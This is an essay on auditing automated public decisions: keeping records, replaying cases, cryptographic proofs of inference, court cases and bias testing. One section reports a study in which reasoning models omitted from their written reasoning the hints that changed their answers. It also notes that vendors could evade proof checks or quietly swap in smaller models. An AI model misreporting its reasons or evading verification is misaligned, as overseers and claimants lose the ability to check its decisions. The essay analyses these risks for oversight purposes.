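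Busuioc recommends that public bodies choose models people can interpret over models made opaque by trade secrets or complexity. Zerilli and colleagues warned that simpler models may be less accurate, which can be a loss when the task is prediction. That doesn't justify using a complex model for something like the €500 limit. Once somebody has settled what the limit means, a coded rule can apply it exactly.

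## Reconstructing a single decision from the record

An overseer who has read a system's rules still has to find out what happened in a particular case. Felten and others who think automation helps with this base their argument on logs and repeatable outputs. The argument is strongest for systems that follow coded rules, and it holds only if the agency recorded the right information when the decision was made.

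### What the record has to contain

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) starts from how English courts review officials. A judge generally examines how the official made the decision rather than whether the result was right. She asks whether he made it himself, considered everything relevant, ignored everything irrelevant and avoided even the appearance of bias. She can often answer such questions about an automated decision by checking which facts went into the model and what the official did with its output, without understanding the model itself.

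She can only do this if the agency kept records. Cobbe and colleagues want agencies to start keeping them when somebody first proposes a system, and to include the contracts, the training data and the tests. For an individual decision, their advice and Citron's 2008 call for audit trails come to roughly this:

| What to record | What an overseer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Each input, and the form, person or database it came from | Compare it with payslips, letters and the claimant's own account |
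| The version of the rules or model | Run the program as it was that day, not as it is now |
| Settings, such as a score threshold or a language model's instructions | Find changes that somebody made without touching the program |
| The output, as the official saw it | Compare it with the final decision |
| Entries, edits and overrides by staff | See what people added or changed |
| The time of each step | Check whether the official decided before or after seeing the output |
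| The identity of everyone who took part | Know whom to question |

Cobbe and colleagues insist that agencies record what actually happens, because daily practice tends to differ from the manual. For example, someone who relied on the procedure for the British tax authority's child benefit pilot would have assumed that staff always checked payroll records before opening an enquiry, but in the wider rollout they checked them last.

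An agency shouldn't record everything, because the files may contain private details that police or thieves might want, and a reviewer may miss an important entry among thousands. Cobbe and colleagues propose that agencies choose what to keep by asking who is likely to question the decision and what that person will need.

### Replaying one refusal

With a good record, an overseer can replay a decision by running the same version of the program on the same inputs. This could help in cases like that of the homeless woman in Citron's Colorado example, who could not tell whether the computer had refused her because of a caseworker's mistake, a wrong rule about staying with relatives or her answer to the "beggar" question.

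Suppose Colorado had kept a full record. A hearing officer would first compare the caseworker's entries with the woman's account. If the caseworker had correctly entered a temporary stay of fourteen days with the woman's sister, the officer could look for the mistake elsewhere. The officer would then run the old version of the program on those entries, and should get "not homeless" again. A different result would mean the record was incomplete or the agency had provided the wrong version.

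Next she would change one entry at a time. If the result stays the same when she changes only the "beggar" answer, but becomes "homeless" when she removes only the stay with the sister, the rule about relatives must have caused the refusal. If either fact were enough for a refusal by itself, changing one at a time would make no difference, and she would have to change both. Federal law disregards temporary stays of less than ninety days, so the rule is wrong, both in this case and for everyone else in Colorado who stayed with a relative for two weeks.

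The hearing officer could not have found a false entry by replaying the case. If the caseworker had typed 140 days instead of 14, the program would have produced the same wrong result every time. Correcting the entry would have required evidence from the woman, her sister or a document.

Some programs are harder to replay than this one. A program may look up a claimant's income in another agency's database, and that figure may have changed by the time of the appeal, so the record must include the figure the program received. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) add in *Accountable Algorithms* that some machine-learning systems update themselves after every decision. The model that refused a claimant may no longer exist the next day unless somebody saved a copy.

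### When the same question gets different answers

Language models cause a further problem because they can give different answers to the same question. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software always pick the most probable token, so in theory the same question should always get the same answer.

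Running a language model again on the same input often doesn't reproduce the original output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test of a large Qwen model at temperature zero. The researchers gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

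Rounding can make a language model's answer depend on how busy the server was. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real systems keep more digits, but a language model does an enormous number of sums, so small differences can still arise. A server handles many people's requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks.

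The researchers rewrote the calculations so that their steps ran in the same order however many requests arrived together. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the system ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, adopted the same approach.

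The overseer may also need the same equipment to reconstruct the decision. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that answers can change with the number and version of the graphics chips. In models that reason at length before answering, a small early difference can grow until it affects accuracy. An agency should therefore record the hardware and supporting software as well as the model's name.

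These experiments didn't involve decisions about benefits or visas, so an overseer can't use them to estimate how often a refusal would have come out as an approval. Differences have less room to grow in a one-word answer than in an essay about Feynman, and in an easy case the model should rarely be close to a tie between approval and refusal. A different outcome is more likely in borderline cases, which people also have the most reason to appeal.

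If an overseer replays a refusal and gets an approval, she can't conclude that somebody falsified the record. But she can replay the decision many more times. If the model approves the claim in 600 runs out of 1,000, the original refusal was close to a coin toss, which is a good argument for having someone look at the claim again. An asylum applicant can't put her case to the same human judge 1,000 times to find out how much luck affected the result.

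The agency may be unable to produce the same answer again, so it has to save the answer along with the exact prompt and any documents the model received. The answer may include an explanation that isn't the real reason for the result, but an overseer can at least see what the official read.

When a vendor retires a version of a model, most people can no longer rerun the decisions made with it. An agency that rents a model over the internet never has a copy. Its records will still name the old version, but only the vendor could run it, and only if it had kept a copy. Running the new version on an old case would show only what the new version does, and the claimant needs to know what the old one did. An agency can avoid this problem by using a model with downloadable weights and archiving it with the software that ran it. Or its contract could require the vendor to keep each version available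 until the time for appeals has passed.

The version named in the record may also be wrong. A vendor can save money by quietly substituting a smaller or more compressed model when its servers are busy. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that customers cannot detect occasional substitutions from the text alone.

### Proving that the announced rule was used

Agencies write their own records, so a claimant may suspect that somebody altered hers, or doubt that the agency applied its official rule to her. Kroll and colleagues propose a way to check without trusting the agency. Their method also lets the agency keep the rule secret, which matters if, for example, knowing the rule could help tax cheats avoid an audit.

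The method has four steps:

1. Before deciding any cases, the agency publishes a cryptographic commitment to its program. This is a short string of characters that works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can work out the program from it, and the agency cannot later pretend that it had sealed a different program.
2. For each case, the agency makes two more commitments, one to the claimant's information and one to the result.
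3. The agency publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the three envelopes belong together. If P is the program, x the information and y the result, the agency proves that P(x) = y without revealing any of them.
4. If somebody challenges the decision, a court can order the agency to open the envelopes. Each has a digital key that works only with the original contents.

A zero-knowledge proof establishes that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Kroll and colleagues give the example of two millionaires at lunch who agree that the richer one should pay. This kind of cryptography lets them find out who is richer without either learning how much the other has.

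With commitments alone, an agency could seal a meaningless file or refuse to hand over the key. A court would then know that the agency had misbehaved, though not exactly how, and might assume the worst about the missing file. The proof in the third step closes most of this loophole, because an agency cannot produce the proof from a meaningless file.

Kroll and colleagues apply the method to the American diversity visa lottery, through which the State Department offers 50,000 visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. The department puts the applicants from each region in random order and takes those at the top of the list, if they prove eligible. Some applicants suspect that the lottery favours certain people, and winners can face reprisals at home from people who think the visa was a reward for secretly helping the United States. Programming errors led the department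 to announce incorrect results in the 2012 lottery, which is unlikely to have eased the suspicion.

Publishing the program would not remove the suspicion. The program takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so anyone who runs it again will get different winners. The department can't publish the list of applicants either, because many don't want others to know they applied.

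The solution is to generate all the random numbers from a single starting number, called a seed. Anyone who has the program, the applications and the seed can then repeat the draw exactly. The department must not choose the seed alone, or it could try one after another until its favourites won. Kroll and colleagues suggest combining numbers from several sources, such as a public ceremony and the applicants. The department would seal the program well in advance, then seal the applications, and finally prove that the announced winners followed from them. It could still cheat by adding fictitious applicants and giving their places to its friends. Preventing that requires additional methods, which researchers have developed for electronic voting.

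An agency that uses this method proves that it applied the same rule to everyone, a property Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity. They acknowledge that the rule may still be bad. Australia's outdated rule on cancellations would have passed this test, because the software applied it to everybody.

The commitments might still have helped by showing that the program had not been updated. If the Australian department had published one for each version of its software, and no new one had appeared when the law changed, anyone who knew about the change could have asked why.

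The agency also proves nothing about whether the claimant's information is true. A caseworker's typing error would go into the envelope with everything else.

A court or an auditor that can demand the program and the files can replay the case directly. It needs only the commitments, which take little computation, to be sure that nobody has replaced the originals. The zero-knowledge proofs are for claimants, journalists and others who cannot demand the program and the files.

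### What such proofs cost in 2026

Checking a proof takes between a few milliseconds and a few seconds, but producing one is much harder. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the agency or vendor has to account for every intermediate result, using a kind of arithmetic that AI chips were not built for.

This is practical for simple calculations. *ZK-SR117* (2026) describes a test on 32,768 real American mortgage applications, which produced proofs of the gap in outcomes between groups without revealing the applicants' data. The test divided the applications into 32 batches, and each proof took less than four seconds. This should also be practical for a program that compares incomes with a limit.

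Language models need far more arithmetic. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes almost 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters correctly processed 2,048 tokens of text. An agency with 10,000 cases of that length would need up to 2,500 hours on one graphics chip, or about a day on a hundred of them. That covers only one pass through the model per case, and writing a long answer takes many. Still, a benefit claim, unlike a conversation, can wait 15 minutes. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a similar system intended for audit logs, regulatory checks and other uses where a delay of minutes is acceptable.

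In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a faster prototype developed with outside cryptographers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from that model. The code is open source. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. *Sable* (2026), a paper about another proof system, notes that FlashProve works with a context of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words of English. Many claimants' files are much longer.

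Song raises a more basic objection. FlashProve's proofs, like those of most such systems, apply to a copy of the model that calculates in whole numbers, while the model that answers customers uses rounded decimals. The two can give different answers when a prompt is long or two tokens are nearly tied, and an honest vendor then could not prove that its answer was genuine.

Song's own system works on the original model and checks a random sample of its calculations. But the system has to tolerate some deviation, and with the standard settings, a vendor could skip just under half of the work every time and still pass. Reducing that tolerance to a tenth means a proof requires about 6.6 times as much computation.

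An agency with a coded-rule system could publish proofs now. One that uses a large language model would probably have to rely on saved records, or on special chips that confirm which program they are running. Using these chips is much faster than producing proofs, but the overseer has to trust the company that makes them.

### The cancelled humanities grants

Overseers have uncovered a good deal without cryptography when a court could make officials hand over their records and answer questions. In 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, an American federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history and literature, had the largest mass termination of grants in its history. Employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created to cut spending, with Elon Musk as a lead adviser, chose which grants to end.

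The American Council of Learned Societies, the American Historical Association and the Modern Language Association sued. This gave them the right to discovery, in which each side of an American lawsuit must hand over relevant documents and its witnesses must answer questions under oath. In January 2026 their lawyers questioned two former DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh. According to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026), the two men described using ChatGPT and keywords related to diversity, equity and inclusion to make the cuts. Cavanaugh said he did not regret that people might have lost income, because reducing the federal deficit was more important.

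On 6 March the scholars asked the judge to rule without a trial. The American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) explains that depositions and discovery records detailed DOGE staff's part in the cancellations.

The judge, Colleen McMahon, ruled for the scholars on 7 May. She found that the DOGE employees had no authority to cancel the grants and had "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics to decide which ones to cancel. One of the projects they rejected was about Jewish women who had survived Nazi persecution. She declared the terminations unlawful and blocked the government from carrying them out. The government appealed.

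Both findings are about the process, as Cobbe and colleagues would expect. A judge can determine whether the DOGE employees had the authority to cancel grants, and which criteria they used, without knowing how ChatGPT works.

People working without software might have left less evidence, though that depends on the people. Suppose Fox and Cavanaugh had skimmed the grant descriptions and cancelled the ones they disliked. The lawyers could still have questioned them and looked for a pattern in the cancellations. But the two men could have said, and perhaps believed, that they had judged each project on its merits, which is harder to say after searching for particular words.

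The software left more evidence than two people skimming a list would have, but less than the endowment's usual review, which DOGE bypassed. In that review, outside experts assess applications and write down their opinion of each one. Judge McMahon found that DOGE's procedure did not even resemble it.

The scholars' organisations could also afford to sue. A researcher who had lost a small grant and had no lawyer could not have made Fox or Cavanaugh answer questions under oath. And she could not have reliably reproduced the decision by asking ChatGPT about her project a year later, because OpenAI might have changed or retired the model by then.

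### The Post Office's Horizon records

While the humanities records helped the people whom the decisions had harmed, computer records in Britain helped send innocent people to prison. From 1999 the government-owned Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. If a branch had less money than Horizon showed, the Post Office held the subpostmaster (the self-employed person who ran the branch) responsible. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting or similar offences in cases that relied on Horizon.

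Horizon had faults that could make it show a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2015, for example, a subpostmaster who ran a branch at Dalmellington in Scotland entered a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen didn't move on, so she kept pressing the key. Horizon recorded four deliveries, totalling £32,000, so she appeared to be £24,000 short.

An overseer checking this record would have seen four entries, each with an amount, a time and a user. Redoing the calculation would have produced the same £24,000 shortfall. To find the mistake, somebody had to compare the record with something outside the computer, such as the amount of cash the Post Office had sent.

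In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. It also found that staff at Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Commitments like those Kroll and colleagues propose would have exposed such changes if each branch had sealed its accounts every evening. But they would not have exposed the error at Dalmellington, because the branch would have sealed accounts that already recorded one £8,000 delivery as four.

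English law made the records hard to challenge. Until 1999, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this rule impractical, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then went back to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A defendant therefore had to find some sign of a fault in a system that she could not inspect.

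Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, tried to do this. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon and received only some of it. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, along with 38 others, and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions in 2024.

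In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how the law should treat computer records in criminal cases. The presumption still applied in England and Wales at that point.

Bringing back the old rule might not achieve much. Prosecutors could satisfy it by calling a witness who knew the system and had noticed nothing wrong. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted such evidence from a store detective familiar with the shop's tills. The Post Office could presumably have found someone to say the same about Horizon.

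A more useful rule would require anyone who relies on a computer record to disclose the system's known faults and who could have altered the data. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in Horizon, but the subpostmasters on trial generally did not see it.

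## Obtaining reasons that can be contested

A complete record lets an overseer work out how a decision came about. A claimant who wants to appeal also needs to know why the agency thinks the decision was right. Suppose a log shows that a city refused a woman a rent subsidy because a program gave her 52 points and the cut-off was 60. To justify the refusal, the city still has to explain why the law allows it to count points in this way and why people with fewer than 60 should get nothing.

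### Causes and justifications

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish two complaints about machine learning that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too complicated to follow. It is nonintuitive if people can follow a rule but can't see why it makes sense. A simpler description makes a model less inscrutable, but someone puzzled by a strange rule needs to know why the rule is there.

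One model for predicting complications from pneumonia, for example, learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. This was true of the patients in its data, because people with asthma monitor their breathing, go to hospital sooner and get more urgent treatment. Anyone who knew a little about asthma could see that the rule was a bad guide to who needed care. But if the model had relied on skin cancer instead, even a specialist might not have known whether the connection was real or a fluke. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model, including the options they rejected, so that others can judge whether they took enough care.

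Their article is about private companies such as lenders. A government agency has more to justify, because a factor can predict accurately and still be unlawful to use. If people from one region overstayed their visas more often, a model that used region would predict overstays better, but the agency might have no right to hold an applicant's region against them.

Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, argues that the law requires reasons because people are inscrutable and prone to bias and error. The requirement has never depended on officials describing their thoughts accurately. An official who has to write out her reasons may notice a gap in them, and other people can compare them with the facts and the law. Strandburg therefore thinks defenders of opaque models misunderstand the requirement when they argue, as they often do, that nobody can see inside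 an official's head either.

An agency can justify much of an opaque model in the same way. It can explain what the model predicts, which facts it uses, which past cases it learned from, and how officials should combine its score with other evidence. The only part the agency may be unable to explain is how the model got from one person's facts to her score.

Knowing the basis for a number or recommendation matters most in unusual cases. An official can apply a legal limit on blood alcohol without knowing how legislators chose it. But a judge deciding whether to depart from a recommended sentence has to know what the recommendation is based on. An official with a risk score can't sensibly adjust for a claimant's recent illness without knowing whether the score already reflects it.

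### Two true explanations of one refusal

Suppose the woman who applied for the rent subsidy is called Marta. The city's program starts everyone on 70 points. It takes away 2 points for every €100 of monthly income, and adds 4 points for each year the applicant has lived in the city and 4 for each child. Marta earns €1,500 a month, has lived there for two years and has one child, so her score is:

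70 − 30 + 8 + 4 = 52

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the result to change. Marta is 8 points short, so both of these are true:

- Had your income been €1,100 a month instead of €1,500, you would have received the subsidy.
- Had you lived in the city for four years instead of two, you would have received the subsidy.

If the city sends her only the explanation about income, she will probably check her payslips. She may find that the city counted a one-off payment of €400 as regular income, in which case she should win her appeal. If the city sends her only the explanation about residence, she may look for an old lease to prove that she arrived earlier, or argue that the law doesn't allow the city to favour long-standing residents. The legal argument could help every newcomer, but she would have no reason to make it if she had read only about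 her income.

A common method, proposed by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, is to report the smallest change that would have reversed the result. But a programmer has to decide how to compare euros with years. To reverse Marta's result, her income would have to fall by 27% or her time in the city would have to double, so the income change is smaller in percentage terms. The programmer could instead divide each change by the typical difference between applicants, which is €400 for income and ten years for residence. The income change would then be 1 and the residence change 0.2, so Marta would be told about residence.

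American credit law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons, but Selbst and Barocas observe that it gives no formal guidance on how to measure which reasons matter most. Whoever designs the explanation, usually the agency or its vendor, makes that choice and may prefer the reason least likely to lead to a lawsuit.

Some designers would report only changes that the claimant could make herself. This helps someone who wants to succeed next time, but it will always leave out her age and her birthplace, even if those are the factors she has most reason to challenge. Wachter and her colleagues conceded that people will probably need to understand the logic of a decision to contest it. Marta cannot learn from either of her explanations why a year in the city counts as much as €200 of income, or why the cut-off is 60.

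A counterfactual can also mislead other people. If Marta's new neighbour earns €1,100 and reads her letter, he may assume he will qualify. But he has no children and has lived in the city for less than a year, so he would score only 48.

The city could avoid choosing which facts to show Marta by giving her the whole calculation, which fits on one line, or by letting her change each fact on a website and see how the score changes. Neither works as well for a model that combines hundreds of facts in complicated ways. People who experiment with such a model are likely to settle on a simple rule that fits the few examples they have tried but is wrong for others. A list of every fact that made a small difference would be too long to be useful, and any way of shortening it would be arbitrary.

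Other software explains a complex model by building a simpler one that imitates it. In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) consider such after-the-fact explanations of very little value to policymakers who want transparency. Like Busuioc, they would rather use a model that people can understand directly, where appropriate, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

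### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write a fluent explanation of any decision, including its own, but it generates the words by their probability, as it does in any other text. If it refuses a claim and then explains the refusal, it will tend to write what people usually write to justify refusals. Nothing in this process ensures that the explanation matches the calculations that led to the refusal.

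Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can affect the answer because the model uses it as input. But something else in the file can also affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Developers often train these models by rewarding correct answers, and a model can reach a correct answer without accurately reporting how.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the models switched to the answer in the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The reasoning that omitted the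 hint was longer on average, so the models had not left it out to save space.

The percentages are a poor guide to how often a model in a government office would misreport its reasons, because both models are now old and exam questions with planted hints are very different from benefit claims. But the experiment does show that a long, careful-looking argument can omit the fact that changed the answer. In a claimant's file, that fact might be a foreign-sounding name or a caseworker's note that the claimant seemed dishonest.

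People misreport their motives too, and an official who explains a refusal months later may be defending the decision rather than recalling the reasons for it. American courts hold an agency to the reasons it gave at the time, and they could do the same when a model wrote those reasons. Once an official adopts the model's text as the agency's reasons, a court can check whether the facts and the law support them, even if nobody knows how the model produced the text.

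But this would preserve less of the benefit of giving reasons. Strandburg compares reason-giving to showing your work in a mathematics class, where writing out the steps exposes mistakes. An official who can't think of a good reason to refuse a claim may decide to approve it. If she can get a page of plausible reasons in seconds for whichever result she prefers, she may never notice that her own were weak.

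Good written reasons also don't justify a decision if its real cause was unlawful. For example, a claimant has a grievance if the agency would have approved the same claim from someone with a different name. If a model made the decision, an overseer can check for this by rerunning the claim under another name, much as Chen and colleagues compared answers with and without a hint.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

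In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached this result, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic facts. But the information it gave her, including her score, indicated that her credit was very good.

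An Austrian court ruled that this explanation was inadequate. The Vienna city authorities, who were responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although it had told her nothing more. She challenged their decision, and the judge asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what information the law entitled her to.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The main purpose of this right is to let people give their view of the decision and contest it. The explanation must therefore be concise and easy to understand, and a company can't comply by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail.

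An expert appointed by the Vienna judge had wanted the woman to receive the formula and the value it gave to each fact about her. He also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the company had told the truth. Under the CJEU's ruling, the formula would not be enough without an explanation she could understand. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its rule that generally denied people access when a trade secret was at stake.

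The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, so an agency giving one would still have to choose whether to tell Marta about her income or her residence.

The words "actually applied" matter because the Austrian woman had already received an explanation that seemed to contradict the decision. An agency should not be able to comply with the ruling by giving a plausible account that doesn't match what its software did. That makes it risky to rely on a language model's own description of its reasoning.

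This right binds public bodies as well as companies but, like the European duty to notify people, it applies only to purely automated decisions. A public body might try to avoid such rules by having an official sign each decision, but the CJEU had already made that harder in a 2023 case about a German credit agency. It held that a score can itself be the decision if a lender relies heavily on it (*Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*). In that case, the bank refused a loan almost every time the score was too low.

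### Visa refusals in Canada

Canadian judges concentrate on the official's written reasons. Farzad Farshid, a 26-year-old Iranian with a degree in computer engineering, applied in 2023 to study computer systems and networking at a college in Toronto. A visa officer refused him a permit because the course seemed redundant given his education and career, and because the officer was not satisfied that he would leave Canada afterwards.

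Farshid asked the Federal Court to review the refusal. He argued that the notes on his file showed that Chinook 3+, a version of the software officers use to process applications, had made the decision before the officer opened the file. In *Farshid v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024), Justice Whyte Nowak replied that the impact of this was "far from clear and invites speculation". She had to determine whether the decision was reasonable and the procedure fair, whatever the software had done.

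She then compared the officer's reasons with the evidence. Farshid's employer had promised him a different job after the course, but its description matched that of a job he had held from 2018 to 2020. He wrote little in his study plan about why he needed another qualification. She upheld the refusal.

Farshid lost, but he received reasons specific enough to contest, and a judge considered his objections. However, if the software had selected him for refusal and the officer had then written reasons to justify that result, this kind of review would probably not have revealed it.

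Justice Whyte Nowak was following *Haghshenas*, a 2023 work permit case. According to an extract published by the legal blog BC Injury Law, the judge in that case found that a visa officer had made the decision, although software had assembled some of the information. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* explains that, under this ruling, whether a decision is reasonable does not depend on whether an agency used AI.

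This approach can help applicants too. According to the Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association (CILA), the court in *Mehrara*, another 2024 case, found the refusals of study permits and visas unreasonable for reasons unrelated to Chinook. The applicants could therefore win without proving anything about the software. But they had also argued that using Chinook was unfair, and the judge's answer entitled them to know "not much at all" about it, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

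Applicants will find it difficult to prove that software made the decision. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI* cites a case in which speculative concerns about Chinook were not enough, and predicts that courts will demand substantial evidence. Chinook's spreadsheets might provide some, but in *Ocran*, a 2022 case described in CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision Making*, the immigration department had not kept them. The judge dismissed the case on other grounds and did not decide whether the court record was deficient without them.

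What judges ask for could change which records agencies keep. Deeks (2019), in *Judicial Demand for Explainable AI*, predicts that if American judges insist on explainable AI as part of an agency's reasons, agency heads will have their staff use it regularly in anticipation of litigation. By the same logic, Canada's immigration department has little incentive to keep Chinook's spreadsheets while it can win cases without them.

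Marta would need both kinds of protection. Under the European ruling, she could find out how the city had used her income and how long she had lived there, but an accurate account of the formula would not show that the city was right to reward long residence. A judge who took the Canadian approach would check whether the city's stated reasons justified the refusal, but might not ask whether they were the reasons the program had applied.

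### Letters that feel fair

Reasons also affect whether people think an agency has treated them fairly. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) reports an experiment in which 4,250 people in Germany judged three imaginary official decisions. The decisions concerned an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a graduate applying for a master's course. Some participants read letters with a human signature, and others read that the decision was entirely automated.

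The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. Some gave none, some only referred to the "applicable regulations", and some stated a general rule. Others added one of two kinds of reason specific to the case. In the mother's case, the letter said either that the centres she had chosen had no places, or that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.

On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, participants rated human decisions more than 0.47 points higher on average than automated ones when the letter gave no individual reason. The gap fell to 0.17 when the letter gave the cause of the refusal and to 0.21 when it gave a counterfactual. Individual reasons raised the ratings of both kinds of decision, but raised those of automated decisions more.

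In the university case, individual reasons reduced the gap to less than 0.1, which could easily have been due to chance. The gap in the asylum seeker's case was no longer statistically significant either, but at about 0.2 it was as large as the average across all three cases, so it may not have closed. In the daycare case, a clear gap of 0.26 or 0.36 remained, depending on the type of reason.

These results are useful to a government that wants people to accept automated decisions, since people are more likely to obey the law when they think its procedures are fair. But they are weak evidence that reasons make officials more answerable, because the participants could not check whether the reasons were true. A convincing false reason would presumably have received the same rating.

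Participants gave higher ratings to letters that only mentioned the "applicable regulations" than to letters with no reason, although nobody could base an appeal on that phrase. When a human had decided the university application, participants rated the letter that only mentioned the regulations about as fair as the letters with individual reasons, and fairer than the one that set out the general rule.

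The daycare ratings are a little more encouraging. Participants preferred the letter explaining that the chosen centres were full to the one suggesting that the mother could have looked further away. The explanation they preferred is also easier to contest, because the mother could ask the centres whether they had any places.

A letter that makes people feel fairly treated could even make officials less answerable, if people with a good case then decide not to appeal. Researchers could test answerability better by putting a mistake in some of the letters, such as the extra €400 in Marta's income, and counting how many readers notice it and know how to object.

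## Testing the whole caseload for error and bias

An applicant cannot learn from even a well-reasoned refusal letter whether the agency refuses people like her more often than others. To find out, an overseer has to test many decisions together. Critics of automation point out that one faulty rule can harm many people, while supporters argue that such a rule is also easier to test than the habits of many officials.

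### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose two groups of applicants have equally good claims, but an agency refuses 10% of one group and 11% of the other. In a few hundred cases, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Statisticians often design a test to have a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If p and q are the two refusal rates, the test needs roughly this many decisions from each group:

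7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

The multiplier 7.85 comes from the 5% significance level and 80% power. With rates of 10% and 11%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0979) ÷ 0.0001, which gives about 14,700 cases in each group.

An official who decides 1,000 cases a year, half from each group, would need about 29 years to decide enough cases. A national system can decide them much faster. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, offers advances to people who can't wait for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) puts the number of advances in 2024–25 at 1.4 million. At that rate, a system would decide enough cases in about eight days if the two groups were the same size.

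Larger biases are easier to find in one person's work. If an official refused 10% of one group and 20% of the other, fewer than 200 decisions from each group would be enough to detect the gap, or about five months' work. An overseer could also combine the decisions of thirty officials and have enough to detect the smaller gap within a year. But she would be testing their average, and if half favoured one group and half the other, the biases would cancel out. If she found a bias, she would have up to thirty people to correct. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan agrees that bias is easier to measure in a centralised automated system than in scattered human decisions.

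By the time an overseer has 14,700 decisions about the second group, the extra one percentage point has led to about 147 extra refusals, whether those decisions took a week or 29 years. The important difference between the official and a national rule arises if nobody runs the test. The official will go on refusing about five extra people a year, while a national rule that covers 500,000 people in that group will refuse an extra 5,000.

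### Re-running cases, comparing errors and checking by hand

An overseer can re-run old cases through software with one fact changed, as Felten proposed. She might change "woman" to "man" in 10,000 files and count how many results change. If the system follows coded rules, a single changed result proves that the fact mattered. A language model's answers can vary even when the file stays the same, so she would have to run each file many times.

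As one of Felten's readers pointed out, this test can miss a bias if the system infers the applicant's group from other facts, such as sex from part-time work. *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes a method that starts by estimating which facts about a person cause which others. An overseer can then adjust for facts that depend on the applicant's background, but will have to defend estimates of what the applicant's life would have been like with a different background.

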